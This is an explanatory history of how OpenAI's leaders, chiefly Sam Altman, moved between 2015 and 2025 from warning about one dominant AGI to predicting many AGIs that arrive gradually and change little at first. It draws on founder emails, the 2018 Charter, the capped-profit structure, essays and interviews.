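# How OpenAI's leaders came to speak of many AGIs and a gradual arrival

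## What OpenAI's leaders said about AGI's value and power before 2023

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits everyone. In the early years, its leaders often said that whoever reached AGI first might hold almost unlimited wealth and power. From 2023 to 2026, they increasingly said that there would be many AGIs, that reaching AGI would change little at first, and that the term was no longer useful.

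Altman was running Y Combinator, which funds startups, when OpenAI began, and has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, was previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Sutskever was a leading researcher at Google before he became OpenAI's chief scientist; he left OpenAI in 2024. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Altman until February 2018. He later sued the company, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public.

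### The terms

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This test is economic, so a system could pass it without being conscious or thinking as people do. The word "most" leaves plenty of room to argue about when a system has passed.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. It means AI that does better than any person or organisation at the most demanding intellectual work. OpenAI has recently used the term in nearly this sense. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported on the company's policy proposals for a time when AI systems outperform the smartest people.

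Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, while a fast or "hard" one may last months, weeks or less. In a multipolar world, several independent parties control AI of comparable power. The opposite is a world where one system or developer is so far ahead that nobody else can catch up.

### 2015: many AIs against one

The founders wanted to be first and wanted nobody to dominate, and Altman expressed both wishes in his earliest emails to Musk. In May 2015 he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Both messages appear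 in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails from the court case between Musk and Altman. The planned governance was less distributed, since a foundation would own the technology and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide when it was unclear how to use it "for the good of the world".

In December 2015, OpenAI's launch announcement publicly called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (reprinted in Conn, *OpenAI Announced*, 2015). The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman about the launch. In the interview, Musk described two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and the other a small number, and said that "probably many is good" (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Should AI Be Open?*, Slate Star Codex, 2015).

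Levy then asked whether an open laboratory would be arming a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that humanity keeps its bad members in check because most people are good and act together. He expected "many, many AIs" to hold back the few people who meant harm in the same way, and thought this more likely than a future with "a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else". If that one AI went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, he said, nothing could counteract it. Elektor, an electronics magazine, printed the same words.

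The idea of many AIs checking one another is as old as OpenAI. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected that it would. But the analogy holds only if the AIs are roughly equal in strength, most of them are controlled by well-meaning people or behave well on their own, and the defenders have time to react. Altman did not spell out these conditions in the exchange.

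Alexander's essay went straight for the last of these. If AI moves slowly from below human level to above it, he wrote, the world will probably contain many AIs of about equal ability, and OpenAI's plan makes sense. In a hard takeoff the plan stops being useful, because so little time separates the first useful AI from AIs that nobody controls. He gave two reasons to take a hard takeoff seriously:

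- Evolution needed about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get from there to nuclear weapons. Most of the differences in intelligence that matter in practice therefore sit in a narrow band, which AI might cross quickly.
- Once researchers have the basic principles, the rest of the road may consist largely of adding hardware. Computers have no skull to fit through a birth canal.

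Alexander also saw a tension in the fear of concentrated power. If a company grew strong slowly, the government would be willing to regulate it or break it up. A company could overpower the government only if its AI improved too fast for officials to respond, and in that case giving everyone an AI would not help much. He added that publishing designs would let the least careful developer set the pace of development, since anyone could download them and skip the safety testing.

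The founders received the essay by email, and Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016. He accepted the core of the objection, writing that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it came closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange in its first public answer to his lawsuit.

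That answer changed what distribution meant. In the interview with Levy, Altman had promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, so there would be many AIs, held by many people. In Sutskever's email, many people would receive the benefits, but one laboratory could keep the method, so power could still be concentrated in one place.

### 2017: the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

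By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. That July, Sutskever wrote in an email to Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much computing that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which put the earliest date between 2023 and 2025. He advised OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and saw a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". It is hard to find the many AIs of the 2015 launch interview in this email, which describes AGI arriving overnight in one laboratory, most likely the one with the most hardware.

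Raising the money required a company that could take investment, and the founders fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", while OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's laboratory DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over.

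That email refers to "the AGI" and "the final AGI", in the singular, and takes for granted that whoever controlled the company would control the AGI. In 2015 the proposed safeguard against domination had been to have many AIs, but the email instead proposes a better governance structure for the one organisation that would have the AGI.

The email is good evidence of what the founders feared, since they wrote it privately and said they had held these worries back for fear of losing their partners. It is weaker as a forecast, because they were also negotiating, and a large danger strengthened the case against giving Musk control. OpenAI (2024) published the full thread that December, during the lawsuit, in a post written to show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company. The thread is also awkward for Altman, because Sutskever and Brockman asked him why he wanted the title of chief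 executive so much and whether "political goals" drove him, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* noted.

### 2018: the Charter and its promise to step aside

Brockman wrote to Musk at the end of January 2018 that OpenAI should say publicly that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI made this a commitment in the Charter it published that year. It was worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race" without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

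A promise of this kind makes sense only if AGI arrives at a definite point, observers can tell when a project is getting close, and reaching that point matters so much that the runner-up does more good by helping than by finishing second. If AGI came as a long series of improving products from several companies, there would be no obvious moment to stop and no single project to assist. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build a safe and beneficial AGI, so one success by any sufficiently careful developer would be enough.

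Other lines in the Charter leave room for many AGIs and a gradual arrival. Its definition of AGI refers to "systems" in the plural, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI expected several developers to have AGI, since one developer can own any number of systems. OpenAI also said it believed AI would have broad effects on society before AGI, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden arrival. It committed to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", a concern that applies whether the world has one AGI or several. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026, published eight years after the Charter, leave out the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) reported.

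### 2019: the light cone and the profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI had to explain to investors what AGI might be worth. Altman said that if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the remark, which became one of Altman's best known. In physics, the future light cone of an event is everything that a signal from it could ever reach. Taken literally, Altman was saying that one company might come to own everything of value that humanity could ever produce.

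He said "might", and nobody should read the phrase as an estimate. It does show how he thought about the top of the range, though, and the legal structure that OpenAI announced in March 2019 followed the same reasoning. OpenAI (2019) created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the control of the original nonprofit's board. It worked in three steps:

1. Investors and employees put money or labour into the company and received a stake in it.
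2. Each investor could collect returns up to a fixed multiple, which was 100 times the investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.
3. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, to spend for the benefit of humanity.

A hundredfold cap matters only if a company earns sums with few precedents in business. OpenAI said it expected to earn that much if it succeeded, generating "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger claim from Brockman, who expected "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", with all but a fraction returned to the world. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps added up to about $272 billion.

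This applies the single-AGI view to finance. If one developer captures most of the value, who gets the gains depends on that developer's bylaws. A less flattering but compatible reading is that talk of limitless value helped a young company raise money and made a hundredfold return look restrained. In the same announcement, OpenAI also made the much smaller claim that AGI would have "as broad impact as the computer itself". A later restructuring removed the hundredfold limit on investors' returns and left the nonprofit with 26 percent of the company, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

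### 2021 and 2022: wealth for owners, and no single day

In his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) imagined housing, education, food and clothing halving in price about every two years for decades, because AI would push the cost of many kinds of labour towards zero. The title refers to the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything in the decades after that, including making scientific discoveries. AI would also help to build better AI, in a "recursive loop of innovation" that would speed up the process.

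In this essay, the gains go to owners of capital in general, above all the owners of companies and land, rather than to a single company. Altman therefore proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay it 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land. Every adult would receive an equal payment. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, so if both doubled in ten years, they would be worth $160 trillion. Altman assumed that the tax itself would lower these values by 15 percent, to $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, which is roughly the $13,500 he promised to each of 250 million adults.

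The essay's figures are surprisingly modest. Altman based the doubling of company values on average growth over the past century, and treated any extra growth from AI as a bonus. Yet he also wrote that the next hundred years would bring more technological progress than all the years since humans first controlled fire. The two claims are consistent, because gradual change can add up to an enormous effect.

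Early in 2022 Altman was more explicit about timing. At a seminar of the research organisation GovAI, the economist Anton Korinek asked him how the world would get to AGI. Altman expected an accelerating process rather than "an all at once moment" or a takeoff lasting one day or one week, according to the transcript in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). He wanted OpenAI to release its systems continuously, so that people and institutions would have time to adapt and researchers could learn how to align the systems with human wishes well before AGI. He described a gradual arrival again in a January 2023 interview.

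Later in the same session the economist Phil Trammell asked whether AI was more like the radio, where the inventor hardly mattered, or the atomic bomb, where history would have gone very differently if the Nazis had built it sooner. Altman replied that it "matters hugely" how AI is developed and who gets there first. He said he thought about this ten times as much as the economics, and that it was really why OpenAI existed. When pressed, he said that who develops AI matters less in the short term, but much more for AGI in the long term. So by 2022 Altman no longer expected the sudden arrival described in Sutskever's email, but he still believed that the first developer's identity could be decisive.

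### Four claims that can come apart

From 2023 on, OpenAI's leaders often combined four claims: there will be many AGIs, AGI will arrive gradually, it will matter little at first, and "AGI" is no longer a useful term. These claims answer different questions, so a speaker can accept any of them and reject the others, even though together they sound like one calmer outlook.

The number of AGIs and the speed of their arrival are separate questions. Several laboratories using similar methods and chips could all reach AGI within the same few months, so that many AGIs arrive suddenly. A single company could instead stay ahead through ten years of steady progress and end up as the only one with AGI. Alexander's argument connects the two questions: a fast takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up, so evidence for a slow one makes many AGIs more likely, though not certain.

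Whether there will be many AGIs also depends on what one counts. A company might run a million AI agents that are all copies of one model and all follow the company's instructions. They would be a million systems but only one independent power. Altman's 2015 argument that many AIs would restrain a bad one requires many independent powers.

How quickly AGI arrives is also a separate question from how much it changes. A capable system could appear overnight and change little for years, while businesses reorganised their work and regulators decided what to permit. A slow arrival can also transform everything, as it does in Altman's 2021 essay. Someone who claims that AGI will matter little at first may still expect an upheaval a decade later.

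The term "AGI" may be too vague to put a date on, because people disagree about which tasks count and how well a system must do them. That vagueness does not mean that the technology is weak or that nobody will gain lasting power from it. A speaker can drop "AGI" and make the same predictions about superintelligence.

Before 2023 OpenAI's leaders had already made the first two claims in some form. Altman and Musk favoured many AIs in 2015, and by 2022 Altman expected AGI to arrive gradually. The other two claims had little precedent. OpenAI had treated the word "AGI" as useful, making AGI the trigger for its promise to step aside. Under its agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's rights would also change once AGI was declared.

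## 2023 and early 2024: several AGIs and a gradual transition

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Altman for StrictlyVC, a publication about startups and their investors. StrictlyVC Download published the recording as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on ChatGPT and Our Future with AI*, and a reader posted the passages on safety as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*.

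Loizos asked whether Altman worried that Google and many startups would turn OpenAI's work into a commodity. Altman said he hoped so, to some degree. He wanted "several AGIs in the world" to allow for multiple viewpoints and "not have anyone get too powerful". He said that as intelligence and energy became cheaper, everyone would share in the surplus, in access to the systems and eventually in governing them. He conceded that this was "not great from a business standpoint", but he expected OpenAI to be fine, partly because the cap on investors' returns left it no reason to chase "all of the infinite dollars out there". When Loizos brought up Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, Altman praised its people and said that several AGIs were better than one.

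He said competition was good "at least until we get to AGI", but he did not say what should happen then, or how several developers should treat one another once they all have AGI. The limit fits the Charter, in which OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI.

Loizos then asked how AGIs could have different viewpoints if developers trained them all on the same data. Altman answered that society would set broad limits, and each user might write a few pages of personal values for the AI to follow within them. He thought this was much better than "one system where one tech company says here are the rules". But one company could offer all those settings on one model and still hold all the power, since it could change the limits or switch the service off.

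Altman still described AGI's possible effects as enormous. In the best case, he said, AI might discover more in a year than humanity had in seventy thousand. The worst case was "lights out for all of us", which Fortune quoted in the headline of an article by Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*.

### Why sooner and slower might be safer

When Loizos asked how far away AGI was, Altman said that the question got harder to answer as AGI got closer, because the change would be "much blurrier, and much more of a gradual transition than people think". He described a grid of possibilities in which takeoff begins soon or late and is slow or fast. In an interview that March he gave rough figures, saying that takeoff might start the next year or in twenty years, and might last one year or ten. He thought an early start and a slow takeoff was the safest combination,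 and told Loizos that the world was probably heading towards it.

Altman gave his reasons on 24 February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay he signed alone. The passage on the grid appears in the copy that readers discussed on the Alignment Forum, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that a slow takeoff gives researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and gives society more time to adapt. He added that an early start seemed "more amenable to coordination" and would make a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

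A compute overhang is a stock of hardware that developers could immediately use for a new method. If nobody found the right method for AGI for twenty years while chips kept getting cheaper, the world would by then have enough hardware to run it on a vast scale, and AI could leap ahead in weeks. If the discovery came while hardware was scarce, each further step would have to wait for new chips and data centres.

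Readers disputed this in the comments on *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* at LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. One objected that developers could still spend much more on computing, so an AGI that came very soon would arrive with a large overhang of available hardware. Another replied that waiting would enlarge the overhang, since after a ten-year delay AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends Altman's conclusion more carefully. It argues that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, that a moratorium on large training runs would enlarge it, and that a year during takeoff is more valuable than a year before it. But it allows that larger safety gains from other sources could outweigh these considerations.

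Altman's own plans made the argument harder to accept. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objects that someone who fears an overhang should not be raising money to make more chips. Altman told an interviewer in March 2024 that computing power would be "the currency of the future" and that the world should invest heavily in making much more of it. The post's author later added in a comment that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. OpenAI could answer that chips create an overhang only if they go unused, and that it uses them as fast as it gets them. That is fair under the strict definition of an overhang, but takeoff was supposed to be slow because chips were scarce, and more hardware lets every developer scale up a new method faster.

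Altman did not explain in the essay why an early start should help coordination. A likely reason is that few organisations could build AGI in 2023 and more would be able to later. If that was his reason, it is in tension with what he had told Loizos a month earlier, because having fewer developers makes coordination easier but also makes it easier for one of them to dominate.

### A gradual start and a quick finish

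The February essay defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a looser definition than the economic one in the Charter. Altman wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and that progress would continue from there, perhaps at the past decade's pace for a long time.

This is the clearest early statement that AGI would be a stage in a longer process. Altman still thought that if progress continued at that rate, the world could become "extremely different" and the risks could be extraordinary. He also thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, OpenAI expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". The gradual part was mainly the approach to AGI and the period just after it.

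The essay also raises the older worry about one dominant party. Altman warned that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could do grievous harm to the world, as could a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. A decisive lead is possible only if rivals fail to keep pace, so Altman evidently thought that several AGIs might exist for a while and one party might still pull away later.

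### Iterative deployment

OpenAI connected gradual arrival to safety through a policy called iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models so that society can adapt to each. OpenAI tests each model internally and with outside experts, then releases it while it is still fairly weak. Users find strengths and faults that the company missed, and OpenAI corrects the faults and applies the lessons to the next model. Meanwhile, governments, schools and employers see what the technology can do and have time to write rules. OpenAI said the aim was to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations, in which there is no chance to recover from the first serious mistake.

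Altman gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. The Singju Post published the interview as *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. He said OpenAI had finished the model the previous summer and had since worked on testing it and making it behave as intended. He was not proud of ChatGPT's biases at launch but thought GPT-4 had improved on them a lot. He called the alternative, in which the public saw nothing until a company released an extremely powerful AGI, "really scary".

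The policy depends on lessons from weak models still applying to strong ones. Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI had a training method that worked at the current scale, but admitted that he did not think anyone had yet found a way to align a far more powerful system. If a system behaves differently as it grows more capable, or a fast takeoff leaves no time between releases, practice on earlier models may be of little use. OpenAI nevertheless went further in this direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported that the company wrote in a later blog post that it now saw AGI as the product of steady improvement and preferred to learn about safety from the systems in use.

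Critics' more immediate objection was that releasing impressive products makes rivals hurry. One LessWrong reader wrote that ChatGPT "did massively accelerate race dynamics", and that short timelines help coordination only if companies are really trying to coordinate. In the comments on the Loizos transcript, another reader said that ChatGPT had pushed Google to compete harder and drawn billions of dollars into rival AGI projects. A third pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot much earlier and used it for research without publicity, although its leaders believed that public demonstrations would help them raise money. So a laboratory could study these systems without speeding up the race, though the public would have less time to get used to them.

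OpenAI had three answers:

- Altman told Loizos that it was better to start society's adjustment while the stakes were low than to put out "what the whole industry will have in a few years" with no time to prepare.
- The February essay conceded that the balance could shift. If releases did more harm than good, for example by "accelerating an unsafe race", OpenAI would significantly change its plans.
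- OpenAI had held GPT-4 back in part to avoid speeding up the field, according to a LessWrong commenter who cited its paper on the model.

The first answer depends on rivals coming anyway, and Altman's account casts some doubt on how soon they would have come. He told Loizos that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to outside developers for about ten months, and that OpenAI had kept urging them to build a chat product, which they never quite did. Loizos mentioned that Google had told its staff its own system was too imperfect to release. The launch therefore probably brought forward a race in products, whatever its effect on the underlying research. A weakness of the second answer is that OpenAI did not say how anyone would recognise an unsafe race or who would decide that one had begun. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the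 post to a statement from ExxonMobil that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat.

If ChatGPT drew money and talent into rival laboratories, it also raised the chance that several of them would reach AGI, as Altman hoped. OpenAI's releases may have both spread power more widely and left everyone less time for safety.

### March 2023: "We're going to contribute one"

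Altman had told Loizos that he hoped for several AGIs, and he later predicted them in an interview with Fridman, a podcaster who interviews scientists and technologists. Fridman asked how OpenAI would outcompete Google and other large companies while keeping safety first. Altman said there would be "many AGIs in the world" and OpenAI would "contribute one", so it did not need to beat everyone. When Fridman suggested that Altman was very likely to be among the people who created AGI, Altman replied that there would be many teams.

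Fridman asked Altman whether so much power might corrupt him. "For sure," Altman said. He wanted decisions about the technology, and about who runs it, to become more democratic over time, although OpenAI had not worked out how. He said any future in which one person was in control was "really bad".

Altman's preference for many systems was less settled than these answers suggest. Fridman wondered whether a superintelligent planner would do better than Soviet planners had. Altman expected that it would, but asked whether it would do better than a hundred or a thousand superintelligent AGIs in a liberal democracy. He then wondered how much of that competition could happen inside one system. Perhaps much of the competition that produces good ideas could, but internal debate can't replace separate owners as a restraint on power, because whoever controls the system can override its conclusions.

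Altman still believed that AGI could earn far more than a hundred times what investors had put in, and said he was a little afraid of companies with an incentive to "create and capture unlimited value". He also said someone had told him that OpenAI had "shipped an AGI" and that daily life was carrying on as before. He did not think GPT-4 was an AGI, but said he got the point.

### May 2023: one authority over several developers

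On 22 May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

They made two main proposals for governing it. The leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. The world would also probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This body would have the power to inspect, audit and restrict any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects could keep building models below that level without licences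 or audits.

The three men assumed there would be several developers, and saw this largely as a difficulty. They thought superintelligence would be so hard to stop partly because "the number of actors building it is rapidly increasing". Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, they wrote, and even that might fail. Their idea of a joint government project would also reduce the number of developers by combining many efforts into one.

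In their 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever and Brockman had tried to prevent an AGI dictatorship through the governance of a single company. They now wanted an international authority over many companies. All three authors saw public control as the main safeguard for superintelligence, and they did not suggest that rival systems would restrain one another.

### March 2024: power after the board crisis

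OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after staff and investors revolted. When he returned to Lex Fridman's podcast the following March, he said he expected the road to AGI to be "a giant power struggle" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*).

Fridman told Altman that whoever builds AGI first gets a lot of power, and asked whether he trusted himself with it. Altman did not dispute the premise. He said that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI, that no company should be making these decisions, and that governments needed to set rules. He also acknowledged that the board had been legally entitled to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own. This was uncomfortable for OpenAI, which had long presented its structure as protection against misuse of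 AGI. Altman said that competition gave people better and cheaper products but could contribute to an arms race if developers were careless, and that he already felt some of that pressure.

He had grown impatient with the term AGI. He called the question of when humanity would build it "very poorly formed", because people defined AGI so differently, and preferred to ask when a system would be able to do some particular thing. He described AGI as a "mile marker", closer to a beginning than an end. He still had a demanding definition of his own. A major change in the world was "part of what AGI implies" for him, though he ruled out anything on the scale of a singularity, and he said GPT-4 had not made the global economy feel materially different. He thought a system that significantly sped up scientific discovery would be a huge deal.

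By this standard, an AGI that changes little on arrival is almost a contradiction in terms. Altman had not yet claimed that AGI would change so little, though he had made the other three claims. He was already arguing that "AGI" was too vague a term to put a date on, but he kept using it, and OpenAI's Charter and its agreements with Microsoft still depended on it. The firmest of the four claims was that AGI would arrive gradually. This was both a forecast and the basis of OpenAI's release policy, though it came with a warning that the last stages could be fast. Altman also predicted many AGIs, which the number of serious rivals made believable. It was still only a hope that they would stay evenly matched and so stop anyone from becoming too powerful.

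## Late 2024 to 2025: an AGI that arrives and changes little at first

By November 2024 Altman was predicting that AGI would arrive with little effect on society. He repeated the prediction in at least four more interviews over the next thirteen months. In the same period he published two essays that forecast enormous change in the longer run.

### November 2024 to January 2025: "it will matter much less"

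On 4 November 2024 the startup podcast 20VC released an interview in which its host, Harry Stebbings, asked Altman which startups OpenAI would crush. According to Recall's summary of the recording, *Sam Altman* (2024), he warned that patches for the weaknesses of current models might soon lose their value, because OpenAI was on a steep path of improvement. Altman also predicted that in five years technology would be improving at an "unbelievably rapid" rate and people would be saying that "the AGI moment came and went". Yet society would have changed "surprisingly little", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. His example was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges text messages with it can't tell it from a person. He said that five years earlier people would have told you computers were not going to pass, but that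 life went on after they did.

A month later, on 4 December, Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Altman at the DealBook Summit, The New York Times's annual business conference. Heath's article for The Verge, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, quoted Altman's guess that "we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". Altman said the world would carry on in mostly the same way and grow faster, with "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. He expected economic disruption to take longer than people thought, because "there's a lot of inertia in society". He said that perhaps not much would change in the first couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes".

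He added that many of the safety concerns he and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, took him to mean that the most dangerous problems might lie on the way from AGI to superintelligence. This was a bigger departure from OpenAI's earlier position than the remark about the economy. The Charter had placed the danger in the last stretch before AGI, when a race might leave no time for precautions. If the danger comes later, developers have more time to prepare, but they can no longer use the arrival of AGI to judge when to be careful.

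In a Bloomberg interview published on 5 January 2025, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. OpenAI had drawn up a scale of five levels of progress, and he said each level had people who would call it AGI. He hoped the levels would describe progress more specifically than a yes-or-no answer about AGI.

Two days later TED released *Sam Altman on the future of AI and humanity* (2025), his conversation with the psychologist Adam Grant on the podcast *ReThinking*. Grant asked for an unpopular opinion about AI. Altman said it would not be as big a deal as people thought, at least in the short term, but "Long term, everything changes." He believed OpenAI could launch the first AGI "and no one cares that much", and that twenty minutes later people would be thinking about dinner. Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Genuinely Believes OpenAI Will Launch the First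 AGI* also quotes him as saying that humans were living through a once-in-history transition, in which they would stop being the smartest thing on the planet. In 2017 the founders had feared that whoever built AGI first could become a dictator. Altman still expected OpenAI to be first, but he now thought people would quickly turn their attention elsewhere.

### The two essays of 2025

Altman published *Three Observations* on his blog in February 2025. He described AGI, "a weakly defined term", as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The observations concern the economics of AI:

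1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore multiplies the bill by the same factor.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. Between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, the price of processing a fixed amount of text fell about 150-fold.
3. The value of each further step in intelligence rises "super-exponentially".

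Together, these observations are an argument for spending more. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources and value is the exponential of intelligence, the two functions cancel, so doubling the resources doubles the value. If value rises faster than exponentially with intelligence, it eventually outgrows spending. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His conclusion depends heavily on the third observation, for which he gave no figures.

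He then imagined an AI agent with the skills of a software engineer a few years into a career, which could handle tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would not have the biggest new ideas, but there might be a million such agents, in every field of knowledge work. He thought AI might spread into almost everything, as the transistor had, with the gains widely shared. "Life will go on mostly the same in the short run," he wrote, and people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. But he thought that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone alive in 2025 put together.

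In June Altman went further, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that it would be gradual. The singularity, a term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise, usually means a point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had already arrived, that systems able to reach novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and wrote that if it ever let people do a decade's research in a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. He described robots that could build other robots as another self-reinforcing loop.

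He expected the 2030s to be "wildly different from any time that has come before", although people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought the change would feel manageable because "wonders become routine", and because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The second point is mathematically correct, since an exponential curve has no point where it suddenly takes off. But it is less comforting than it sounds, because if something doubles every year, the tenth year adds 512 times as much as the first, and people who coped easily with the first year may not cope with the tenth.

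### October to December 2025: "whooshing by"

Windows Central had used the phrase "whooshing by" in its report on the 20VC interview. Altman himself used it in October 2025 on a podcast with Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm a16z, transcribed in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He said the popular conception of the Turing test "went whooshing by", and the world "freaked out" for a week or two before everything went on. Torenberg later asked whether people should be less convinced about AGI, since some had found GPT-5 disappointing. "AGI will come," Altman answered. "It'll go whooshing by." He said the world would not change by the "impossible amount" one would expect, because people and societies are much more adaptable than they think. He agreed with Horowitz's suggestion that it would not be the singularity, but said he still expected "some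 really strange or scary moments".

Four months earlier Altman had written in an essay that a singularity was under way, and in July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. These statements are consistent if Horowitz meant a sudden change and Altman, in the essay, meant a gradual one. But a forecast about the singularity is hard to check when the word's meaning changes between interviews.

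In December 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Altman for the Big Technology Podcast. Kantrowitz (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* that Google's new Gemini 3 model had put OpenAI into a "Code Red". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes Altman as saying of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's Charter had defined it since 2018. He proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He said it had not changed the world much, though it would in the long term, "but okay, fine, we built AGIs". He called the present a "fuzzy period" in which more and more people thought AGI had been built.

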